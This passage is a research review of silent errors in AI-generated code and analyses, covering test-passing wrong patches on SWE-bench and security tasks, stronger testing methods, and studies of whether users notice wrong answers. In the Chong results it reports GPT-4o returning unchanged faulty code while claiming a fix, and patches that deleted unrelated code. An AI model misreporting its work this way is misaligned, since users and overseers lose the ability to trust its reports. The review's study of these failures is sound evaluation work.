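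Test suites were available for 157 of the commits, and the human-written code passed all of them. Two PhD students also inspected the generated code for all 212 commits, tracing what it would do with inputs that had triggered the original bug. They worked independently and agreed on every patch.

| Model | Passed the suite | Failed the suite | Could not be tested | Judged correct, of all 212 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
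| GPT-4o | 124 | 19 | 14 | 69 |
| Ministral3 (14B) | 84 | 33 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 77 | 21 | 59 | 48 |

The published counts give only a minimum for the number of passing patches that were wrong, because they don't link each patch's test result to its inspection. In FFmpeg, 56 of GPT-4o's patches passed, but the reviewers judged only 10 of its FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the passing ones were wrong. Across the seven projects with test suites, the same subtraction gives at least 69 wrong patches among GPT-4o's 124 passing ones, or 56%. The minimum is 64% for Ministral3 and 44% for Qwen3-Coder.

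The reviewers sorted the incorrect patches into five groups. GPT-4o's 143 divide as follows:

| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 76 |
| Code that uses undeclared names and won't compile | 29 |
| No change to the original code | 15 |
| Partial fix | 14 |
| Deletion of unrelated code | 9 |

Many commits add no test for the bug they fix, so the faulty code may already pass the suite, and a model can return it unchanged and pass again. GPT-4o did return faulty code unchanged for a bug that could crash a program, and wrote that it had fixed the problem. In a typical partial fix, GPT-4o repaired one of two memory leaks in a function. The suites were better at catching damage to existing features. For example, packcc's tests failed when GPT-4o deleted the program's handling of three special characters.

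These rates are probably too high for current agents. GPT-4o is from 2024, the other two models are small, and agents now usually run their code and revise it. FFmpeg also accounts for two-thirds of GPT-4o's minimum.

### Repairs that leave a security weakness

Ordinary tests use ordinary inputs, so they can miss a fault that matters only when someone attacks the program. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on 150 security tasks. A framework is the software that organises a model's work, sometimes by giving several copies of it roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. Some tasks required a safe version of insecure code, and others required a fix for a real, published vulnerability. All seven frameworks used the older GPT-4o-mini, and together they produced 1,030 valid runs.

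Each patch had to parse and pass the available functional tests. Software then searched it for known dangerous patterns and estimated whether outside input could reach a dangerous operation. In 252 runs, the patch passed the functional tests but failed a security check. The lead author read all 252, confirmed 170 as silent failures, and classed the other 82 as false alarms. Of the 170 silent failures, 131 had a plain vulnerability, and in the other 39 the agent had attempted a relevant defence but left a plausible way around it. A second author independently judged 35 cases, and their judgments agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

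The 170 confirmed cases fall into three groups:

- **Omission (82 cases).** The agent left out a protection that the task required. In about half of these, it kept a dangerous operation and made only superficial changes around it.
- **Introduction (52 cases).** The repair added a weakness that the original code didn't have, sometimes in extra files such as build scripts.
- **Inadequacy (36 cases).** The agent added a defence that an attacker could bypass.

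In one case, an agent limited the length of an input but still passed it to the same unsafe operation. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Some frameworks had reviewing agents, but these did not stop the confirmed failures.

The 170 cases make up 16.5% of the valid runs, but this is not a general error rate. Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find varied kinds of failure, and they reviewed only the patches that a security check had flagged. The count would omit any vulnerability that neither check detected.

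### Adding tests to SWE-bench

Much of the evidence on stronger agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code, then writes a patch. The benchmark checks the patch with hidden tests taken from the human developers' fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality.

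Researchers found early on that wrong patches could pass their tests. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a manual review of 251 patches written by an agent using GPT-4 found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a curve-fitting function whose tests covered missing data only when both coordinates were missing, and a faulty patch from an IBM agent passed them.

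Some of these errors are easy to find because the project's existing tests catch them. SWE-bench can miss them because it runs only the test files that the human fix changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three agents, and 68 (7.8%) failed.

In 2023, EvalPlus greatly expanded the tests in HumanEval, an early benchmark of small Python problems, and found more wrong code that had passed the original tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for whole projects. A model wrote new tests using the issue and the human fix, then added tests for relevant lines that no test had reached. It also wrote deliberately faulty patches, called *mutants*, that passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to catch them. Zhong and colleagues had used altered queries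 in a similar way to choose their test databases.

| Tests added | Tasks on which a passing patch now failed | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial new tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for unreached lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests against mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Covering more lines added only one point to the fall, while the mutants added more than three. This may be because a test can run a faulty line without checking an input on which the fault changes the result, as in the shipping function.

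The full set of new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first to fifth place. Some new tests, covering 53 tasks, were too strict at first because they required incidental details of the human fix. The researchers corrected those tests before reporting these results. Excluding rejections on the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the 11,041.

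In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete. Only seven had boundary or off-by-one errors like the one in the shipping function. Another seven mishandled data types. One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches for this task didn't convert the password to text first, but they passed the original test because its password was already text.

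Incomplete fixes are also common among patches that fail the benchmark's tests. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 243 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The models rarely had trouble finding the code to change, and more often chose the wrong way to change it or misunderstood the problem. Misunderstandings occur on short tasks too. One task in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) was to detect a particular kind of nesting in a string of brackets. All six models treated it as the more familiar problem of checking whether brackets balance. The tests caught that mistake, but they would have missed it if they had included only strings on which the two problems have the same answer.

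### Comparing two versions

*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for different results. Comparing the shipping function with a correct version on every whole-dollar total from $0 to $200 would reveal one difference, at $50, without anyone having to work out the 201 expected charges by hand. But the method requires a second version and, as with SpotIt's comparisons of queries, a difference doesn't show which version is right.

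Wang and colleagues used a model to write tests that either the agent's patch or the human fix would pass, but not both. They found that 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human fix. Running all the developers' tests had missed 215 of these.

They then inspected 77 of the 260, judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't settle the other 51. A generated test may use an input that the issue never mentioned, and the human fix isn't necessarily the only acceptable way to handle that input. They applied the sample's error rate to all 260, added the wrong patches that only the developers' tests had caught, and estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

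Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In one mathematics library, a setting made the program wrongly reject ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The agent turned off the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was in use. The program then accepted ordinary points, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it was supposed to reject.

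Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *SWE-Proof*. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 Verified tasks. An AI auditor then tried to write tests that the human fix passed and the model's patch failed. It succeeded for 31.5% of the passing patches, which left 58.2% of the tasks. If the mix of differences was similar to the one Wang and colleagues inspected, many of them would be hard to call right or wrong, so 31.5% is better read as a rate of disagreement with the human fix than as an error rate.

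Earlier work on automatic repair gives a clearer measure of how many known errors differential testing can find. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on 638 patches to Java programs. Comparing the patches with human fixes on randomly generated inputs exposed 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong, a recall of 72%. It also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of these were actually wrong and six were false alarms.

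### Testing general rules

In *property-based testing*, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and software generates many inputs to look for a violation. This doesn't require a second version of the code. For a function that calculates the shop's revenue, the rule could be that adding an item to an order's list, without changing the order's amount, leaves revenue the same. A function that adds the order's amount once per item would break this rule as soon as the software added a second item.

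Testing some rules would not reveal the fault. For example, "a larger order is never charged more for shipping" holds for both the correct shipping function and the faulty one. Testing "orders of $50 or more ship free" would reveal it, but only if the software tried a total of exactly $50. If it tried 100 random whole-dollar totals from $0 to $200, the chance of including $50 would be 1 − (200/201)<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. With 1,000 totals, it would be over 99%.

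Wu and colleagues review a related tool, Opad, which applies the very general rules that a program should not crash or misuse memory. It rejected 321 (75%) of 427 patches that researchers had labelled wrong. However, adding it to an automatic repair system produced only one more correct repair, because rejecting a bad patch doesn't supply a good one. Rules this general would also miss the shipping error, since the function runs normally and returns a valid amount.

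### Wrong code and code that maintainers reject

A patch can behave correctly and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches from five models. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI. METR published the results in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the project's official code.

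Of the 296 patches, 265 passed the benchmark's tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. METR adjusted this figure for strict or inconsistent reviewing, because the reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged.

The maintainers recorded whether a rejected patch failed to fix the issue, broke other code or had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Poor quality can make a project harder to maintain, but it isn't a silent error. Code quality explains some of the differences between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on it than the Anthropic models. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would.

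The shares below all concern patches that had already passed their tests, but they measure different things.

| Study | Passing patches | Further check | Share that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | All the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | Comparison with the human fix, then inspection of a sample | About 11% judged wrong |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | Strengthened tests | 19.8% |
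| Ma and colleagues | 425 | Tests written to separate the patch from the human fix | 31.5% |
| METR | 265 | Maintainers' decision, including style | About half |
| Chong and colleagues, GPT-4o | 124 | Manual inspection | At least 56% |

The most useful range for wrong behaviour on SWE-bench Verified is about 11% to 20%. The lower figure excludes patches whose correctness nobody could determine, and the higher figure depends on model-written tests that may still reject some valid patches. Both figures come from agents that are no longer among the strongest.

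### Tests that the agent writes

Agents often write their own tests. These can catch slips, but a model that misunderstands the task may put the same mistake in both the code and the tests. For example, if a $5 charge should be waived on orders of "$50 or more" and the model reads this as "more than $50", it may write a test that expects the charge on a $50 order, and the faulty function will pass.

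Wu and colleagues measured this problem on 449 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 229 patches that passed a set of model-written tests, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. After the system used the test results to revise its patches, 251 passed the model-written tests, but 64 of those (25.5%) failed the hidden ones. So 22 more patches passed the model-written tests, but only eight more passed both sets. GPT-4o's failure rate also rose, from 33.0% to 35.9%.

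*SWEPatchTest* (2026) examines whether generated tests can separate correct patches from wrong ones. In the best configuration, a model wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the human fix for 59.3% of the tasks. The tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one for only 9.2% of the tasks. This standard is demanding, since one misjudged patch fails the task, but the result shows that a test can reproduce the original bug and still misjudge other patches.

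### Whether the benchmarks are still in use

Both main versions of SWE-bench have lost much of their credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions may have been in models' training data. OpenAI recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro instead.

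OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but after an audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests checked too little to catch an incomplete fix. AI-assisted review found this fault in 4.1% of the tasks, and engineers found it in 9.4%. Other tests rejected correct code because they required details that the task description never gave.

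The audit may understate the number of thin tests, because OpenAI closely examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. When Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. This was slightly more than on Verified, so Pro's harder tasks had not come with better tests.

SWE-bench Verified is still in use. The research group Epoch AI upgraded its software for running the benchmark in February 2026, although its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". Researchers also still use it to study testing itself, as Ma and colleagues did in September 2026.

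### Why business questions are harder to test

A test needs an expected result. Wu and colleagues explain that it can come from an existing test, a new test of a requirement, another version of the program or a person's judgment. Software projects often have several of these sources. When developers fix a bug, the old code is a guide to how everything else should behave, and they can add a test with each fix.

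The sales manager usually has none of this. Nobody knows last month's revenue until someone calculates it, and rerunning the query on the same data returns the same wrong total. An analyst could test the query by running it on the shop's two orders. The expected answer is $300, so a result of $500 would expose the fan-out. But someone has to build that test, which is more worthwhile for a monthly report than for a question a manager asks once. The test also requires someone to define revenue, and if that definition is wrong, a query that uses the same definition will still pass.

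An existing dashboard could serve as the second version in a differential test, but if it contains errors, it can mislead just as a benchmark's faulty reference query can. Wu and colleagues describe the same danger in software, where tests copied from a faulty program's behaviour can preserve its faults.

Code's advantage is a matter of degree, because software requests can be vague too. Wu and colleagues cite a review of 300 SWE-bench tasks in which 10% of the issue descriptions lacked necessary information, such as a name or an exact piece of text.

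To measure how much a complete description helps, Ma and colleagues wrote a formal specification for each of the 500 Verified tasks. A formal specification states the required behaviour precisely enough for software to prove that code is correct for every input the specification covers. With these specifications, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 95.1% of the tasks, up from 85.0%, and almost all the passing solutions were also proved correct. When the model had to write its own specifications, it did no better than without any. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by AI reviewers. Most of the rejected ones correctly described only part of the required behaviour, so a program could be proved to meet them and still not do what the issue required.

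## How often people notice a wrong answer

When there is no test for an answer, the person who asked is usually the last check on it. The *notice rate* is the share of wrong answers that their users recognise as wrong. It is hard to measure in a working company, and complaint counts are not a reliable substitute because the same number of complaints can come from very different error rates.

Suppose the shop's agent gives 1,000 answers and gets 10 complaints. If everyone who notices an error complains, and nobody complains about a right answer, then:

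complaints = answers × error rate × notice rate

Ten complaints fit all of these cases:

| Error rate | Wrong answers | Notice rate | Complaints | Wrong answers still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |

The complaints show only that at least 1% of the answers were wrong. The true rate could be well above 5%, because people who notice an error don't always report it. Someone in a hurry may just correct the number or ask a colleague. If users notice a fifth of the errors and report half of those, then 10 complaints imply 100 wrong answers, including 80 that nobody noticed.

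The corrections that Anthropic's data team tracks have the same limits. Every few hours, an agent searches the company's chat channels for phrases such as "you're missing the fraud filter", drafts a one-line fix to the documentation and sends it to the person responsible for that area. The corrections also become test questions. But only someone who knows about the fraud filter can point out that it is missing. An error that nobody notices leads to no fix and no test question, so over time the tests may mostly cover the kinds of error that people can see. Anthropic publishes no count of corrections, so it is unknown how often people there notice a wrong answer.

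A company could estimate how often its users notice wrong answers by having an analyst check a random sample. If 20 of 400 answers were wrong and users had already objected to four of the wrong ones, they would be reporting about a fifth of the errors. The estimate would be rough, since four out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%.

### Whether people check at all

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did.

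These are self-reports of habits, mostly with general chatbots, and they don't measure how many errors people find by checking. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. Silent errors in data analysis are often of this kind, such as a revenue figure that is 7% too high but looks normal.

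The most common method, mentioned by 25%, was to compare the output with another source, often a search engine. A search engine can confirm a historical date but not a company's revenue last month, which is not on the web. The sales manager would have to check a dashboard or ask a colleague in finance, and might be using the agent to avoid having to ask.

Some respondents had stopped checking because the answers were usually right, so the notice rate could fall as an agent improves. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 4% to 2%, and its users, who now trust it more, notice a quarter of the errors instead of half. Per 1,000 answers, complaints fall from 20 to 5, but unnoticed errors fall only from 20 to 15. A team that watched the complaints would think the problem had shrunk by three-quarters.

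The software engineering students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) knew that AI could be wrong, but at first they did little or no checking without running into problems. Later in their projects, they no longer understood their own code well enough to fix it. One student, short of time, responded by switching to a different AI model.

### Business users looking for mistakes

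Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether people like the sales manager can find errors when they try. Their 10 participants were professionals in marketing, sales and business development. All had degrees, and none had professional experience in programming or data science. They reviewed an AI system's work on eight tasks, using 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an invented television company.

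For each task, Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, wrote and ran code, then explained its methods and results. Participants saw the explanation but not the code. Virk and Liu corrected any explanation that didn't describe the code accurately. Each response had at least one flaw.

The conditions favoured careful reading. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of which might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base payment.

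No flaw was consistently detected. Only one person found many of them, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. A few examples show what the participants were up against:

- One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000. Five of the 10 participants noticed.
- Another asked how to maximise sales. The AI kept every factor within its past range, which ruled out spending more on advertising than before. Nobody noticed.
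- A third asked why sales peaked suddenly on certain dates. The AI ignored holidays and seasons, and most participants missed this even though they worked in marketing or sales.

None of the three flaws requires statistical expertise to see, so a lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain these results. About 72% of the flaws that participants found involved technical content. Participants were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. This is a concern for data analysis, where a missing filter is a common error that may not be apparent from the explanation.

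Some participants judged the method only in broad terms. One AI response compared two forecasting models and reported the winner's mean squared error as about 134 million, which gives a manager little idea of how good the forecasts are. A marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" and thought comparing two models was productive. Participants also raised mistaken objections, such as one who wanted the AI to use more data for testing a model than for training it.

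Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 new participants and new AI responses. They divided every explanation into clearly marked steps. On half the tasks, they also listed two alternatives for each step, such as a different way to measure a forecast's accuracy. Nine people saw each version of each task.

On the pricing task, eight of the nine people who saw the steps alone noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Only four of the nine who also saw the alternatives noticed. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives were too technical and distracted people from a simple flaw. But on four of the other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found by far the most flaws, even though these flaws had little to do with the alternatives.

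These samples are too small to rank the three formats. Eight out of nine is compatible with a true rate from 52% to almost 100%, and five out of ten with a rate from 19% to 81%. If the format made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two would still occur about one time in seven. The pricing flaw was also the only one for which the steps alone made a substantial difference, so its results probably overstate the benefit.

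Small samples are more useful for ruling out a very high notice rate than for estimating the rate itself. If business users caught this kind of pricing error nine times out of 10, there would be about a 0.2% chance that five or fewer in a group of 10 would notice it. The first survey is therefore good evidence against relying on such users to catch errors from an explanation, but it doesn't give a rate that a company could use in the complaint formula.

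### Analysts and people who know SQL

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) studied 22 people with data analysis experience at a large software company, including programmers, programme managers and a finance manager. Each person reviewed up to four analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter and could see its explanation, its code, the original data, the intermediate tables and the final result. They had no time limit, and an opening exercise with a planted error had taught them to expect mistakes.

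The participants made 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error, and noticed something that might be wrong in 34 of the 52. The published totals don't separate faulty analyses from correct ones, so participants could have questioned anywhere from 54% to 87% of the faulty analyses. The figure is 87% if all 34 concerns were about faulty analyses (34 of 39), and 54% if participants questioned all 13 correct analyses, which leaves 21 concerns for the faulty ones. The share of faulty analyses in which they noticed the actual error may be lower, because a participant could question a faulty analysis for the wrong reason.

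One of the errors was much like the one in the shop's revenue figure. When asked about incoming flights, the AI counted the rows in a table of bookings, so it counted each flight once per booking. One participant thought 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and investigated how the AI had arrived at the number. Another was sceptical at first, but compared the explanation and code with the data and decided the result "looked more or less correct".

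Tables helped people find information that the AI had left out. A participant reviewing a list of the top-rated Nivea products looked through the original data and found a separate brand, Nivea Men, that the AI had missed. But checking a table against the AI's own reasoning can only catch mistakes in the calculation, not a misread question. In a task about returned purchases, the AI added up the quantities returned when the question was about the number of different products. One participant worked out the expected result from the AI's explanation and code, found that the AI's answer matched, and accepted it.

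*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) reports a study of 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and could therefore read the query itself. They received 12 questions from BIRD. Ten used a commercial text-to-SQL tool built on GPT-4o, and the other ten wrote their own queries. The tool displayed each query beside the question and ran it only when the user pressed a button, so users could read and edit it first.

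Users of the tool spent about 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for people writing their own SQL. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. Of the 65 wrong answers submitted with the tool, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result.

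One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname. The query returned 39 instead of 21. All four could see both the search pattern and the result.

Users who knew SQL missed these 34 errors. The tool didn't save the model's original queries, so nobody knows how many other errors users caught and fixed, or what share they noticed. People writing their own SQL also submitted 26 plausible wrong answers, so the problem isn't limited to AI-written queries.

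Users' satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of four people working with the tool. They said something positive, such as that the query was correct, on 23 tasks, and got 10 of those wrong. Confusion was more informative, as they solved 31% of the tasks on which they sounded confused and 67% of the rest. Four people are too few to rely on, but the pattern suggests that a company should take users' doubts more seriously than their approval.

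Even when people know that a query is wrong, they often can't repair it. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), which extends a 2023 study by Ning and colleagues, researchers gave 26 people a series of queries that were all wrong. Nine participants were new to SQL, 10 had some knowledge and seven were experienced. On each query, they had one of four kinds of help:

| Help available | Queries repaired correctly |
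|---|---|
| None, only the query and its result | 55% |
| Step-by-step explanation with the result of each step | 56% |
| Diagram of the tables and columns | 60% |
| Chatbot that asked about possible errors | 53% |

The differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.82). Difficulty mattered much more. Participants repaired 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. They also did worse on errors involving joins than on simple errors such as a wrong value in a filter, which they could fix without changing the rest of the query.

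Most participants thought the step-by-step explanation helped them find the faulty part, but half said it didn't help them repair that part. Beginners used the explanation on 86% of the queries where it was available, and experienced users on 53%. One experienced user found it slow because "most errors can be found at first glance". The researchers don't report repair rates by experience, so it is unclear whether that confidence was justified.

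A later tool, SQLucid, did better. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, 30 people testing it completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 67% using step-by-step explanations and 56% using a chatbot. SQLucid highlights which part of the question each part of the query comes from and lets people edit the explanation directly. Its users were also the most confident, which matched their higher accuracy.

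### Programmers

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measure of how often people notice a wrong answer. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a function's output and raises an error if it isn't. Reviewing one should be easier than reviewing a whole program. In the study, 86 Python programmers each judged whether 10 AI-written assertions for short functions were correct.

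The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. Random guessing would have rejected 50% of the wrong assertions, but the programmers did better than chance overall because they rejected only 26% of the correct ones.

One function in the study returns the values that two lists have in common, each listed once. A wrong assertion for this function expects the output to keep repeats from the first list. The assertion works on lists without repeats, so a programmer who tries a simple example will see no problem. But if the first list has two 1s and the second has one, the assertion expects two 1s and rejects the correct output. In a think-aloud study, 10 developers often compared each part of an assertion with the function's description, which could make this kind of mistake hard to see.

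False alarms also make complaints a less reliable sign of wrong answers. If programmers with these rates reviewed 100 assertions, 10 of them wrong, they would reject about five of the wrong ones and 23 of the correct ones. Only about one objection in six would be right, so a team might reasonably start to ignore them.

Explaining a known failure is a different task from noticing one, and the form of the explanation can matter a great deal. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), people with and without technical backgrounds looked for the cause of a coding agent's failure. They saw the raw record of the agent's actions, that record with an explanation from a general-purpose chatbot, or a structured report with a diagram and recommendations from the researchers' own system.

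| What participants saw | Technical users who found the cause | Non-technical users who found the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 42% | 18% |
| Record and chatbot explanation | 68% | 52% |
| Structured report | 89% | 76% |

Non-technical users with the structured report did better than technical users with the raw record. But everyone already knew that the agent had failed, so these figures don't measure how often people notice a wrong answer. A user who receives a silent error has no reason to ask what went wrong.

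### How notice rates depend on what people see

Whether the sales manager notices that the $500 figure is wrong depends on what comes with it. A manager who sees only the total would need to know roughly what the shop's revenue is. The query contains the faulty join, but the manager would have to know SQL to recognise it. An explanation might read, "I matched each order to its items and added up the order amounts," which is accurate and sounds sensible. The error is easiest to see in the joined table, where the $100 order appears on three rows, at least in a shop with two orders. In a table with 100,000 rows, someone would have to think of looking up a single order.

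No experiment here compares all four displays on the same error. The table below lists the results that come closest to measuring how often people notice an error, though the tasks were quite different.

| People | What they saw | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business users | Explanation and result | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price | 5 of 10 |
| Business users | The same, in clear steps | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price | 8 of 9 |
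| Business users | Steps with alternatives | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price | 4 of 9 |
| Analysts | Explanation, code and all tables | Raised any concern about a faulty analysis | 54–87% |
| Programmers | Function and assertion, usually with a comment | Rejected a wrong assertion | 49% |

The analysts got credit for raising any concern, while the programmers had to give the right verdict, so these results don't show that analysts notice more than programmers. All the participants also knew that their job was to judge the AI's work, and some could earn a bonus. Someone who needs a number for a meeting in five minutes will probably notice less.

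None of the rows covers people who see only the final answer, although many people receive answers this way. The best evidence on them comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), for which Law, Li and colleagues built a chatbot that links each number in its answer to the steps that produced it. For example, when a user points at "31.3% of users abandon their sessions", a panel shows that the chatbot selected mobile visitors from South Africa and then subtracted the 36% who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who had put something in their basket.

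In one experiment, 90 people whose work involved data analysis each rated 10 claims about an online shop's visitors. Four of the claims were wrong. In one, the researchers had changed a ratio from 1,844 to "over 2,000". In another, the chatbot had supposedly left out the filter for visitors aged 45 to 70, so it reported a figure for all ages as if it described that group.

A third of the participants saw only the claims, a third also saw Python code and its output, and a third saw the linked steps. They rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

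| Shown with the claim | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Linked steps, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones as slightly more accurate than the correct ones. The claims were about different things, so the direction of the gap may be an accident, but there is no sign that people could tell the wrong claims from the correct ones. On average, they rated the wrong claims well on the "accurate" side of the scale.

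Seeing the code helped people notice wrong claims, even though 16 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no coding experience. The code's output was also on the screen, so they could compare a claimed figure with the printed one. Still, an average near zero means that people did not clearly reject many of the wrong claims. One participant wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

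The result for linked steps needs the most caution, because the researchers had marked all four errors in red and none of the correct claims. The experiment therefore tested whether people believe a checker that is always right, not how many errors they would find from the steps alone. To catch the missing age group without the red mark, a reader would have to notice a missing step, and Virk and Liu's participants were bad at noticing omissions. Law and colleagues also measured only ratings, so their results don't show whether anyone rejected a claim or made a better decision.

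### Signals that improve detection and signals that only change trust

The last column of that table can be used to judge any signal a system displays with its answers. A useful signal makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. A signal that shifts belief in both by the same amount changes how much people trust the system but doesn't help them find its errors.

Law and colleagues ran an experiment with another 90 people and 10 correct claims. Average ratings rose from 0.93 with no explanation to 2.44 with code and 2.55 with linked steps. A display that only reassured people could have produced the same result, so an experiment that uses only correct answers can't show whether a display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment with planted errors showed that both displays also lowered belief in wrong claims.

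Explanations in ordinary language can increase trust without improving detection. In the study of assertions, some programmers saw a comment that described what the assertion did. Overall, the comments did not change how often the programmers judged correctly. Comments that misdescribed the assertion lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, but raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. Asking users how confident they feel could therefore mislead someone deciding whether to add explanations to a tool.

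General warnings have the opposite weakness, because they apply equally to every answer. Kelley and colleagues had respondents mark phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "AI can make mistakes" was much less popular than "Verify the results", and some people wanted to know exactly how to verify them. These preferences don't show how often people notice wrong answers. Virk and Liu's participants saw a stronger warning on every task and still missed most of the flaws.

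A more specific signal marks the parts of an output that are likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) describes a test of this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. They corrected three pieces of faulty AI-written code, one with no highlights and two with different kinds of highlights. One kind, which marked words or symbols that the model had given a low probability as it wrote them, was no more helpful than no highlights.

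In one program, highlights meant to flag low-probability words fell on words such as "if" and "return", which were correct. In another, they missed a wrong function name. A model can give a correct word a low probability when there are several good ways to continue a line, and it can give a mistake a high probability.

The other kind of highlight marked the places that programmers were likely to change. To create it, the researchers asked nine other programmers to correct the same code and recorded their edits. These highlights matched the errors much better, but a real tool would have to predict the edits, because nobody would have corrected the code yet.

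Accurate highlights can also make programmers overconfident. One program, meant to convert numbers to base 7, added an unnecessary zero to every result. The edit-based version highlighted only that zero. Deleting it made the program pass all the tests, but one unusual input still gave the wrong output. A programmer who treated the highlight as a complete list of errors would have missed the remaining one.

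A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "this figure may be incomplete", but none of these experiments tested such statements. Like highlights, these hedges would have to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, which depends on how well the model can judge its own work. A specific statement such as "I counted each order once per item" is at least easier to act on than "I'm 90% confident", because it gives the sales manager something to question.

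Anthropic's analytics agent adds a footer to its answers that gives the data's source, how fresh it is, and who is responsible for it. The company ranks its sources in three levels, with approved definitions at the top, then tables described in its reference documents, then raw tables. A footer that reads "raw table, freshness unknown" is meant to make people verify the answer before passing it on.

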